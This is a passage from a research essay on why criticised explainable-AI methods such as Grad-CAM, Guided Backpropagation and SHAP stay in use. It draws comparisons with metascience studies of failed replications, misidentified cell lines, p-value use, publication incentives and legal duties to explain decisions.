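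Mammography looks better, with tests in nine of 14 studies, but the two reviews are hard to compare. Pesapane and colleagues excluded conference papers and preprints. Six of the 14 studies they reviewed used models designed to be interpretable, and only five relied mainly on saliency or attribution maps. No study tested whether the explanations helped radiologists. One benchmark in the review measured how often a map's brightest point fell inside the box a radiologist had drawn around the lesion. The rate was 41% for Grad-CAM, 35% for a variant called Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++, a later version meant to improve on Grad-CAM.

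Brak and colleagues also report that none of the 213 brain tumour studies gave robustness metrics. These metrics measure how well a model's predictions hold up under noise, lower resolution or a different scanner, so their absence isn't evidence about whether saliency maps are unstable.

All four reviews have weaknesses. Only one person selected the studies for the oral cancer review, and Bhati and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of the studies they included.

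### How often researchers test explanations on people

Critics also complained that researchers rarely checked whether explanations helped anyone. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this across the whole field in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in Scopus whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term, then narrowed these to 253 by searching for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read the 253 papers and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, they found that 128 had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

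The true share is probably much higher. The second search covered only titles and abstracts, and required a word like "human" or "user" next to one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "40 participants". Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which covered about 300 papers from leading conferences and found user evaluations in one in five. The total used to calculate the share also includes papers on mathematical properties or on tools not meant for lay users, which lowers the result.

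The figure for the papers the team read is more reliable. Of the 237 papers whose abstracts suggested that people had been involved, 109 (46%) contained no human evaluation. In some, people had only supplied training data or labels to compare with the model's output. In others, the researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. The 128 studies that did include human evaluation were often weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether an explanation seemed good.

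These numbers can't show whether researchers became more careful after the critiques, because Suh and colleagues give one total for the whole decade.

### What papers do with the critiques they cite

Nobody seems to have sampled the papers that cite the sanity checks and sorted them by how they responded. Individual cases show a range of responses, mostly from attribution researchers. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) treats the checks as a standard for a new method to meet. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) introduces a further test. Yona and Greenfeld dispute the checks' conclusions, and Draelos and Carin propose a replacement for Grad-CAM.

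The critiques changed which methods researchers worked on, but not necessarily what users do. A doctor who includes a heatmap in an article on oral cancer may never cite any of these papers.

Only one direct count exists of papers that cite a critique but continue the practice it criticised, and it concerns an older critique. In 2017, Miller and colleagues looked at 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI and found that none had tested its explanations on people. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues flagged, 11 cited this critique, and six of those included a human evaluation. That rate (55%) is almost the same as the rate for all 253 papers (54%), so citing the critique was not associated with better practice in this sample. With only 11 papers, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. The critique gained about 15 citations in 2018–2019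 and about 100 in 2023–2024, so awareness of it was growing.

In the audit of vision transformers, 18 papers similarly cited earlier transformer work without saying whether they followed it, so a reader can't tell whether that work affected their maps. Wall and colleagues therefore counted a paper as relying on an earlier method only if it clearly said so. Measuring how the sanity checks affected practice would require the same rule.

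### Did the critiques make a difference?

Even a perfect yearly count would not show whether the critiques reduced a method's use, because nobody knows how much it would have been used without them. Suppose that 100 papers used Guided Backpropagation in 2018 and 100 did so in 2023, while the number of explainability papers tripled. The method's share would have fallen by two-thirds. The sanity checks might have caused the whole fall, or newcomers might have preferred Grad-CAM and SHAP for other reasons. Rising use wouldn't prove that the critiques had failed either, since it might have risen faster without them.

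It would help to compare Guided Backpropagation with a method that had similar users and similar growth before 2018 but escaped the criticism. Plain gradients are the obvious candidate, because they passed the test that Guided Backpropagation failed. The neuroimaging survey reports that both methods are losing attention, which suggests that Guided Backpropagation might have declined even without the criticism. This evidence is weak, because plain gradients have also been criticised and the survey covers only one specialty. Changes in the networks may also have contributed to the decline, because Guided Backpropagation depends on ReLUs and many transformers don't have any.

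The critiques may also have changed what people conclude from saliency maps without changing how many they publish. Checking this would require reading papers from before and after 2018 and recording what each map was supposed to prove, which the medical reviews did not do. Psychologists have compared citations of a finding before and after a failed replication, but no one seems to have done a similar study of an attribution method.

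Most of this evidence comes from medicine and may not apply to AI laboratories. Medical researchers typically adapt an existing network to their own images and print a few maps in the article, so their habits are easy to audit. Researchers at an AI laboratory can try a method on an internal model and keep or drop it without publishing anything. The vision transformer audit comes closest to covering AI laboratories, since they publish at NeurIPS and the computer vision conferences, but Wall and colleagues did not record authors' affiliations.

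## How slowly do other sciences abandon refuted findings and methods?

Metascience researchers, who study empirically how science works and corrects itself, have measured how often people cite findings in psychology and economics before and after other researchers refute them. Others have traced what happened to faulty cell cultures and a disputed statistical method.

### Findings that failed to replicate

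Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers whose results other researchers had tried and failed to replicate. They compared each paper's yearly citations before the failed replication with those after it, up to 2022. This avoids a comparison with papers that nobody had tried to replicate, which may attract a different amount of attention to begin with.

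A paper's citations usually rise and then level off or fall as it ages, so a plain before-and-after average would be misleading. Clark and colleagues instead modelled the logarithm of the yearly count $c$, plus one:

$$\log(c+1) = u + g(\text{age},\ \text{publication year}) - 0.15\,F - 0.09\,Y$$

Here $u$ is the paper's usual level, and $g$ describes how citations to papers of that period change with age. $F$ is 0 before the failed replication and 1 afterwards, and $Y$ is the number of years since. They compared predictions with and without the last two terms, and estimated that a failed replication reduced average citations by 14%, from 24.09 to 20.82 a year.

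The coefficients imply a larger fall later on. Five years after the failure, the last two terms add up to −0.60, which puts the count about 45% below where it would otherwise have been. The 14% is apparently an average over the first 14 years of a paper's life, including the years before it failed. The five-year fall ranges from about 19% to 57% in the other versions of the model that Clark and colleagues tried.

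All 228 papers failed to replicate, so the study can't show how often they would have been cited otherwise. The failures appeared while psychologists were becoming more critical of their field's older methods. If psychologists started citing all older papers less, the model would count that drop as an effect of the failed replications, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't check whether citations were approving. Some later citations mention the failure, so approving citations probably fell by more than the total did.

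Earlier studies found smaller effects or none. von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, examined 98 articles from 2008 that other teams had tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Compared with the articles that replicated, those that failed to replicate lost 5% to 9% of their citations, a drop that was not significantly different from zero. A general loss of trust in older psychology would affect both groups and cancel out, which may be why this figure is lower than 14%. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, analysed 95 replications from the same project and found little evidence that citations adjusted. Both samples may have been too small to detect a modest fall in citations.

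*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers, including some from economics and from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than the ones that replicated. After the replications were published, this gap narrowed by only about one citation a year, which could be chance. In a sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, which would explain why the failed papers were popular in the first place.

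Citation counts can't show what the citing researchers believe, so for *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) read 604 articles that cited the original studies in four famous cases. They chose cases in which the replication that contradicted the original was much stronger, with 23 to 211 times as many participants. One case was about ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. The original 1998 study had 67 participants and found a very large effect, while the replication had 2,141 and found almost none.

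The 1998 study received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the replication, and 199 in 2019. The share of favourable citations fell only from 79% to 77%, and just 18% of the articles citing the study in 2019 also cited the replication. Researchers responded more to a failed replication of facial feedback, the claim that a person's expression affects how they feel. Yearly citations of the original study fell from 56 to 41, and the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%.

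Some researchers had reasons for keeping their view. The ego depletion replication used a modified, computer-based task, so a defender could argue that it tested something else. Across the four cases, Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that cited the replication but still cited the original favourably. About half of these defended the original, usually by pointing to differences in method, and the rest gave no argument. Most articles that cited the originals didn't mention the replications.

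In economics, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) avoids some of these problems by comparing replicated papers with unreplicated ones that had nearly the same citation history. A paper with 2, 5 and 8 citations in successive years, for example, matches one with 2, 6 and 7 better than one with 1, 4 and 10, although all three total 15. Coupé and Reed started with 204 replicated papers and found matches for between 74 and 142 of them, depending on how close a match they required. Among these, the papers that replications had contradicted did not lose citations as a result.

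Even a prominent critique may reach few readers. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) looked at 56 comments that the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, published on its own papers. The comments averaged seven citations a year, while the papers they discussed averaged 74. Ankel-Peters and colleagues saw no effect on the papers' citations, even when the comment found serious problems. Critics and original authors often disagreed about whether the paper's contribution still stood, so other economists may not have known whom to believe.

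Retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers in which retraction reduced yearly citations by 65% and 69%. A retraction notice is official and appears with the paper, whereas a reader has to find a failed replication and decide what it means. Retracted papers also tend to have worse faults, so the notice may not account for the whole difference.

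The evidence on how failed replications affect the original paper's impact is consistent with anything from no effect to a substantial decline over several years. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026), in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, are testing this with a library of more than 1,000 replications from several fields, comparing papers that failed to replicate with matched controls.

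### How a critique can spread what it attacks

A researcher can also cite a critique as support for the claim it rejects. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, studied three papers that criticised the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. The name comes from experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, in which workers supposedly became more productive whether the lights got brighter or dimmer. Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited the critiques:

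| Critique | Articles read | Affirmed the effect | Neutral | Critical | Cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 277 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 140 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 196 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
| Total | 613 | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

Two-thirds of the articles therefore cited a critique as if it supported the effect. Most did so when discussing how to keep the Hawthorne effect from distorting their own study. An author who needs a reference for the effect may find a paper with "Hawthorne" in its title and cite it without reading it. Readers who see the claim with a respectable source may then copy both.

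Readers convinced by the critique have no reason to mention the effect, so their view usually doesn't appear in the literature. Letrud and Hernes accept that these readers could be the majority. But people learning the subject see only the published articles, most of which treat the effect as real.

Letrud and Hernes suggest that the critiques may have increased the number of papers affirming the effect. Their data can't show this, because authors who misused a critique might otherwise have cited another source for the same claim. The critiques mainly disputed what the factory experiments showed and whether the term was useful. Participants may still behave differently when observed, even if the factory experiments are poor evidence for it. The 404 misused citations are therefore better evidence of careless reading than the 468 affirmations are of false belief.

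Citations to "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers who stopped using Guided Backpropagation because of the paper may never have cited it.

### Cells under the wrong name

A cell line is a population of cells that descends from one tissue sample and keeps dividing in the laboratory. Biologists choose a line for its origin, for example a line from a prostate tumour to test a prostate cancer drug. But cells from one culture can get into another and replace the original cells. HeLa, a fast-growing line from a cervical cancer, has replaced the cells in many other cultures.

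Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 how to use genetic markers to detect contaminated cell cultures, and in 1968 he reported in *Nature* that several human cell lines seemed to be HeLa. Walter Nelson-Rees and colleagues published a long list of contaminated cultures in *Science* in 1981. Since 2001, laboratories have been able to identify human cells by short tandem repeat profiling, which counts repeated sequences at particular places in the DNA.

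Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how many articles describe research on misidentified cells. They took 451 cell lines from an international register, all lines for which no genuine stock seems to exist. For 255 of these, they found the paper that introduced the line and collected every article that cited it. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines. They checked random samples by hand and found that 6.5% of the articles did not belong.

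The two searches found 32,755 articles, which had received an estimated 500,000 citations. The article count is probably too low, because many articles name their cell lines only in the main text. About 57% of the articles dated from 2000 or later, and the number published each year was still growing.

This total does not directly measure persistence, since it includes articles published before anyone had shown that their cell line was misidentified. Horbach and Halffman's case studies are more informative. Biologists reported in 2001 that ALVA-31, supposedly a distinct prostate cancer line, was identical to the line PC-3. Of 22 later articles that referred to ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and only two mentioned the mistake. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments on PC-3 to check that the results didn't depend on the type of cell, and so unknowingly compared a cell line with itself.

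In another case, cells thought to come from the thymus, an organ of the immune system, actually came from a liver cancer. Of the 15 most recent articles citing the paper that introduced them, 13 used them as thymus cells without mentioning the problem. Use of the third line, JCA-1, ended sooner. Researchers learned in 2001 that it was a bladder cancer line, not a prostate cancer line, and the last article to use it appeared in 2009. But 14 of the 18 articles published after the discovery used the line without showing awareness of the error.

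A cell line can become more popular after researchers report that it is misidentified. In 2008, Chan and colleagues reported that the genetic profile of CNE2, a standard model for cancer of the upper throat, matched HeLa, a cervical cancer line. In *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines*, Makowska and Weiskirchen (2024) found 55 articles on CNE2 from the 25 years before 2008, and 361 from 2008 to 2023. Part of the increase reflects growth in research on cell lines for this cancer, from 78 studies in 2005 to 270 in 2020. Some of the 361 articles may mention CNE2 without using it, but almost none reported a test of the cells' identity.

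Using a misidentified cell line does not always spoil the result. Gartler pointed out in 1968 that some experiments can use any kind of human cell. The error matters when the conclusion depends on where the cells came from, as when someone uses HeLa to study throat cancer. Similarly, a faulty saliency map matters when the conclusion depends on what the map gets wrong.

### A statistical method that kept growing

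In null hypothesis significance testing, a researcher assumes that there is no effect and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce data at least as extreme as those observed. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05, the researcher calls the result statistically significant. Many people misread the p-value as the probability that there is no effect, and critics say that many results fail to replicate because researchers rely too heavily on the threshold. In 2016 the American Statistical Association published a formal statement about these problems.

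Emmert-Streib (2024), in *Trends in null hypothesis significance testing*, searched the Web of Science for articles from 2010 to 2022 that contained terms such as "p-value" and "statistical significance". The number of these articles and their share of all articles both rose more than twice as fast in 2017–2022 as in 2010–2015. The share rose fastest in medicine and pharmacology, but in psychology, which had seen some of the fiercest debate, it showed no significant trend in either period.

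This search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so it counted papers that criticise p-values and missed papers that mention them only in the main text. Emmert-Streib also searched the full text of five journals. From 2017 onwards, the share was roughly level in *Nature*, *Nature Medicine* and *PNAS*, fell in *PLOS ONE*, and kept rising in *Nature Communications*, though more slowly than before. The full-text searches are probably a better measure of use, and they suggest growth had slowed in these journals. They don't show that the 2016 statement caused the slowdown. In *PLOS ONE*, for example, the share was already falling before 2016.

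Critics also disagree about what should replace significance testing. Some would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which would still be significance testing. Others would drop the threshold and weigh all the evidence, which is harder to teach and to check. Emmert-Streib found that interest in confidence intervals and Bayes factors, two common alternatives, grew until 2015, but their share of articles then levelled off. He used significance tests to assess these trends and described the analysis as exploratory.

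Significance testing is a less clear case of persistence than the use of misidentified cell lines, because a p-value can be correct and useful if the researcher interprets it properly, whereas a line that comes from the liver can't be a thymus line. Counting the papers that use p-values therefore doesn't show how many misuse them.

### Why a method may outlast a finding

A researcher can usually stop citing a refuted finding by deleting a sentence, but to give up a method she has to find a replacement. A biologist who stops using the CNE2 cell line needs another model of throat cancer, and may no longer be able to compare her results with earlier ones. Someone who stops reporting p-values needs another way to convince reviewers that a result isn't due to chance.

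Methods are also built into software and training. Statistics packages print p-values automatically, and students learn to report them before they learn the objections to them. Emmert-Streib notes that significance testing is considered a gold standard in medicine and psychology, so a reviewer is more likely to question its absence than its use. Laboratories pass cell lines on to one another, often through personal contacts, and mislabelled lines keep their wrong labels.

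Each new paper that uses a method also makes it look more acceptable. Makowska and Weiskirchen point out that researchers choose cell lines based on descriptions in earlier articles. The 361 articles on CNE2 published after the exposure therefore gave newcomers far more examples to follow than the 55 published before it. A method can also stay current for decades. Horbach and Halffman found that papers introducing cell lines before 1980 had continued to be cited for over 40 years on average.

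There may also be no false claim for a journal to retract. Springenberg and colleagues described Guided Backpropagation accurately, and later papers made the mistake of using it to explain why a model chose one class over another. Wall and colleagues found vision transformer researchers who cited only a software library, or nothing at all, and a warning on the original paper would not reach them.

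None of these studies compared findings and methods directly, so they don't prove that methods last longer. Citations to a finding and uses of a cell line are different quantities, and the metascientists who studied cell lines tended to choose lines with a known problem. Also, the faulty cell line JCA-1 disappeared within a decade, while the ego depletion study was still cited as often as ever three years after the replication.

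### Where the comparison with machine learning is weak

A DNA test can settle whether a culture is HeLa, but there is no such test of whether a saliency map is faithful. Researchers still disagree about what the randomisation tests prove, and most of the criticisms apply only to certain uses, so in this respect attribution methods are more like p-values than misidentified cell lines. A cell biologist who ignores a DNA result is therefore making a clearer mistake than a machine learning researcher who keeps using Guided Backpropagation for a purpose that may be legitimate.

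Switching methods also takes much less work in machine learning. A researcher can often replace one attribution method with another by changing a line of code and running the model again, while a biologist may have to repeat months of experiments. Network designs change quickly, and a method that depends on a particular design can disappear with it, whether or not anyone has criticised the method. Both differences should make faulty methods easier to abandon than cell lines.

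Many saliency maps, however, are only illustrations, as in most of the vision transformer papers that Wall and colleagues read. An author whose main result is a classifier's accuracy loses little if the map is wrong, and so has less reason to check it than a biologist has to check the cells on which a whole experiment depends.

Nelson-Rees and colleagues published their list in 1981, 14 years after Gartler's 1967 paper. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" came out only eight years ago, in 2018, so it is too early to say that machine learning corrects itself more slowly than cell biology did.

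Growth can also hide an effect as large as the one Clark and colleagues estimated for psychology. Suppose 100 papers a year use a method, the field doubles in size, and a critique cuts the method's use by 14% compared with what it would have been. The yearly count would still rise from 100 to 172.

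## Why do people keep using methods that have been criticised?

People may keep using a criticised attribution method because they find its pictures convincing, because software makes it the easy choice, or because their careers depend more on publishing papers than on using valid methods. They may need an explanation to meet a legal requirement. They may never have heard of the criticism, or may know about it and have good reasons to carry on. Several of these can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about who uses a method and how.

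### Convincing pictures

If people keep a method because its output looks right, we would expect them to trust the output even when they can't say what it shows or when someone has scrambled it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this on data scientists. The researchers trained models to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so that the predictions jumped at that age.

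Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored a model, five using SHAP and six using a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so plots of the curves show exactly what the model computes. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age 38, and only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average they found 2.5 of the six problems. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

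The team then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. The scrambled charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but didn't significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score on the axis measured.

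The study is good evidence that people trust charts they don't understand, but weaker evidence that such trust keeps unreliable methods in use, because people also overtrusted the GAM charts, which were faithful by design. GAM users did read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, and scrambled charts made them more sceptical of the model. The study used tabular data, not images, and did not test whether anyone would drop a tool after reading a critique of it. In a follow-up, Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners or members of the public misused interpretability tools or overtrusted them.

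Some people use these methods without being convinced by them. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who had built language systems, all of whom had used SHAP or LIME. Only four said that their explanation methods met their goals. The sample is small, but misplaced trust can't easily explain why the other 11 used them.

Visual appeal alone doesn't predict which methods succeed. Guided Backpropagation makes very sharp maps, yet it seems to have become less popular while the blurrier Grad-CAM has spread. It may matter more that a map highlights the object people expect. Online workers saw Grad-CAM's maps as doing this when Draelos and Carin compared them with HiResCAM's.

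### Software that makes the choice

People may also use whichever method their software offers first. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, a page on PyPI (the index from which Python programmers install software), describes a free library. With about a dozen lines of code, a user can draw a Grad-CAM map of any photograph.

The library also makes choices for users who may not know there is a choice to make. For a vision transformer, the page suggests taking the numbers from the start of the last block, where the patches can still affect the prediction. This avoids the blank map that Grad-CAM gives at the very end of the network. But the page doesn't explain why it suggests this, so a user can get a presentable map without learning that other choices would give a very different one.

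The library offers two kinds of smoothing to make maps "look nice" and fit the objects better. Its table of methods lists Eigen-CAM with the note "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". A map that is the same for every class can't explain why a network chose one of them, so "great" probably refers to how the maps look.

Neither this page nor the documentation of Captum, an interpretability library from Meta, warns users about the sanity checks. The PyPI page has ready-made code for Guided Backpropagation and a picture that combines it with Grad-CAM to explain the label "pug". Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* correctly explain how Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass and link to the original paper. The notes in Captum's code include a warning about the method, but it is about how to set up the network's ReLUs.

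Both libraries include ways to evaluate a map, though neither page lists a randomisation test. The PyPI page shows metrics that alter parts of the image according to the map and measure how the model's confidence changes. One of Captum's two metrics, sensitivity, measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. A user who relied on sensitivity alone might choose a map that barely depends on the model, since even an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, is very stable.

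SHAP's documentation does contain a long warning, but about a different mistake. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, simulate customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. The scores show that the model predicts a higher chance of renewal for customers who report more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Customers who need the product more are more likely both to report bugs and to renew, so a manager who read the scores as causal would wrongly conclude that more bug reports lead to more renewals.

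Dillon and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the model with the world. They assume that SHAP shows what the model has learned, and write that its scatter plots show how changing a feature affects the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user can't safely infer this from the SHAP scores for a single input if the model could be complex enough. A scatter plot gives the user more information because it contains many customers' scores, but the documentation would be a natural place to explain the difference.

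If convenience alone explained why people keep using criticised methods, they should switch when a better method becomes equally convenient. HiResCAM is in the same library as Grad-CAM, and users can switch to it by changing one word. The library's table describes it as having "provably guaranteed faithfulness for certain models". Switching would make no difference on a ResNet-50, which the library's main example uses, because the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer. It might make a difference on other networks, but nobody seems to have counted how many people have switched.

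Habit probably matters as well as convenience. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (2025), a review of machine learning in food research, found that people who apply neural networks to images almost always choose Grad-CAM, although other established methods perform about as well.

The same behaviour occurs on a larger scale in statistics. White, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *An observational analysis of the trope*, examined the statistical methods sections of 111,731 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. A third of the papers contained at least one sentence copied from another paper. In 11% of all the papers, a sentence closely matched "a p-value < 0.05 was considered statistically significant", and other stock sentences named the software. White and colleagues argue that reviewers find it hard to criticise common defaults because authors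 can cite past use as a precedent. These figures measure how strong the habit is, but they don't measure how many analyses are wrong, because a copied sentence may still be accurate.

### What publication rewards

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that poor methods can spread even if every researcher is honest. Laboratories that publish more train more of the next generation of researchers, who go on using the methods they learned there. If careless methods lead to more papers, they will become more common even if nobody chooses them in order to publish more.

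Smaldino and McElreath start with statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that power was low in psychology. To see whether researchers had responded, Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power did not improve over the period, and the year explained only about 0.1% of the variation in power between reviews.

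They then built a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each has a power $W$, which is its chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true, and an effort $e$ between 1 and 100, which is how hard it works to avoid false positives. Effort takes time, so a laboratory's chance of starting a study in any round is

$$h(e) = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$$

and its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is false is

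$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals in the simulation publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones, so a study leads to a paper with probability $0.1W + 0.9\alpha$. For two laboratories with a power of 0.8, the formulas give:

| | Careful laboratory ($e = 75$) | Careless laboratory ($e = 15$) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a round | 0.625 | 0.765 |
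| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a study leads to a paper | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Papers per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

The careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many papers as the careful one. It works a little faster, but most of its advantage comes from false positives.

At the end of each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most credit from its papers, sometimes with a small random change to its methods. Over many rounds, effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

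Replication did not prevent this. In one set of simulations, a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. The share of studies that were replications grew from 1% to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum eventually. Some careless laboratories were lucky and never got caught, and they did better than any careful laboratory. Their methods spread because the most successful laboratories were copied.

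The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but not that it describes real science. Smaldino and McElreath did not systematically explore how the results depend on the simulation's settings, though they think the conclusion holds as long as negative results are harder to publish or careless work is faster. They acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge quality. The data on statistical power fit the argument, but power could also have stayed low because researchers misunderstood it or couldn't afford larger studies.

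An author can draw an attribution heatmap in minutes, but checking it with a randomisation test or a user study takes longer and may only show that the figure should come out of the paper. We should therefore expect such tests to stay rare even after prominent critiques, and they did stay rare in the 3D medical studies that Bhati and colleagues reviewed.

In other respects, the simulation fits interpretability research poorly. A psychologist in the simulation can't publish without a positive result, but most papers that contain a heatmap depend on the accuracy of a classifier, so a better-looking map helps the author much less. SHAP also spread too quickly for students founding their own laboratories to explain it. It appeared in 2017, and Kaur and colleagues already described it as widely used in 2020. Researchers can copy successful papers much faster than students can found laboratories,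 and Smaldino and McElreath expect such copying to speed the process up. Critics get rewards too, since NeurIPS published the sanity checks.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that "interpretability lacks clear signals of success". Someone who builds a worse image classifier soon finds out because it scores lower on a benchmark that everyone accepts, but there is no equivalent score for explanations. The paper argues that researchers can therefore publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

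This position paper contains little data on incentives, but it reports that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. That figure concerns whether the work could lead to decisions, not whether the explanations were faithful.

The lack of a reliable score for faithfulness would help to explain why better methods don't replace criticised ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers often judge SHAP and LIME by removing features and measuring the effect on the output, and that such tests have "severe limitations" as measures of faithfulness. These limitations make it hard to prove that a proposed replacement is better.

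### Laws that demand reasons

Some organisations have to explain their decisions even when no reliable method exists. If this pressure keeps criticised methods in use, we would expect the methods to be most common where the law requires explanations, and the law to accept explanations that are merely plausible.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency whose automated assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not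 be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects a person. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them.

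In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected credit applicants the right to know the specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This effectively requires explanations to be faithful, at least for the main factors. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" suggests a similar requirement. But none of these rules specifies how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

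The American commentary also lets lenders choose between at least two ways to select the main reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history. If the averages for all applicants are 35 and 22, she falls further short on income. If the averages for those who only just passed are 28 and 21, she falls further short on credit history. Both answers are accurate and acceptable, but they depend on the comparison, just as SHAP scores depend on the baseline.

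These duties should discourage lenders from using the least reliable methods. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for monitoring explanations in deployed systems, notes that LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction depending on the random numbers it draws. A lender would struggle to defend such an explanation to a regulator who asked why it had refused a loan. The Court of Justice's suggestion also favours running the model again with different data, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend over SHAP scores for this kind of question.

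Legal duties could explain why banks want some method of explanation, but they can't explain most of the known cases in which a criticised method stayed in use. None of these laws requires a researcher to include a heatmap in an article on oral cancer. American lenders have also had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before SHAP or LIME existed.

Less formal demands for explanations may matter more than formal ones. Dillon and colleagues list winning support from stakeholders among the uses of SHAP. When Kaur and colleagues asked participants how they would convince a customer that a model was ready, some relied on the charts and on stories they had made up to fit the charts. A customer who can't check whether an explanation is faithful to the model can only judge it by how plausible it seems.

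### Warnings that do not arrive

Newcomers and researchers in applied fields may never see the critiques. If that is why they keep using the methods, people who know about a critique would use the method less than people who don't, and textbooks and courses would lack warnings.

Guidance on methods can fail to reach its audience. White and colleagues note that one set of guidelines for reporting statistics in medical papers had 303 citations by October 2021, although millions of papers use statistics. They also cite a survey in which only 23% of health and medical journals had a statistical expert review every article. A journal on oral cancer is even less likely to have a reviewer who knows the literature on saliency maps.

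Some material for newcomers does contain warnings. A beginners' course from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States teaches Grad-CAM and then shows examples in which different methods "disagree wildly". It also discusses whether people should use these algorithms at all, and advises users to understand their model, explanation method and data so that they can choose a method that suits the task. This advice is sensible, but beginners are the least able to follow it.

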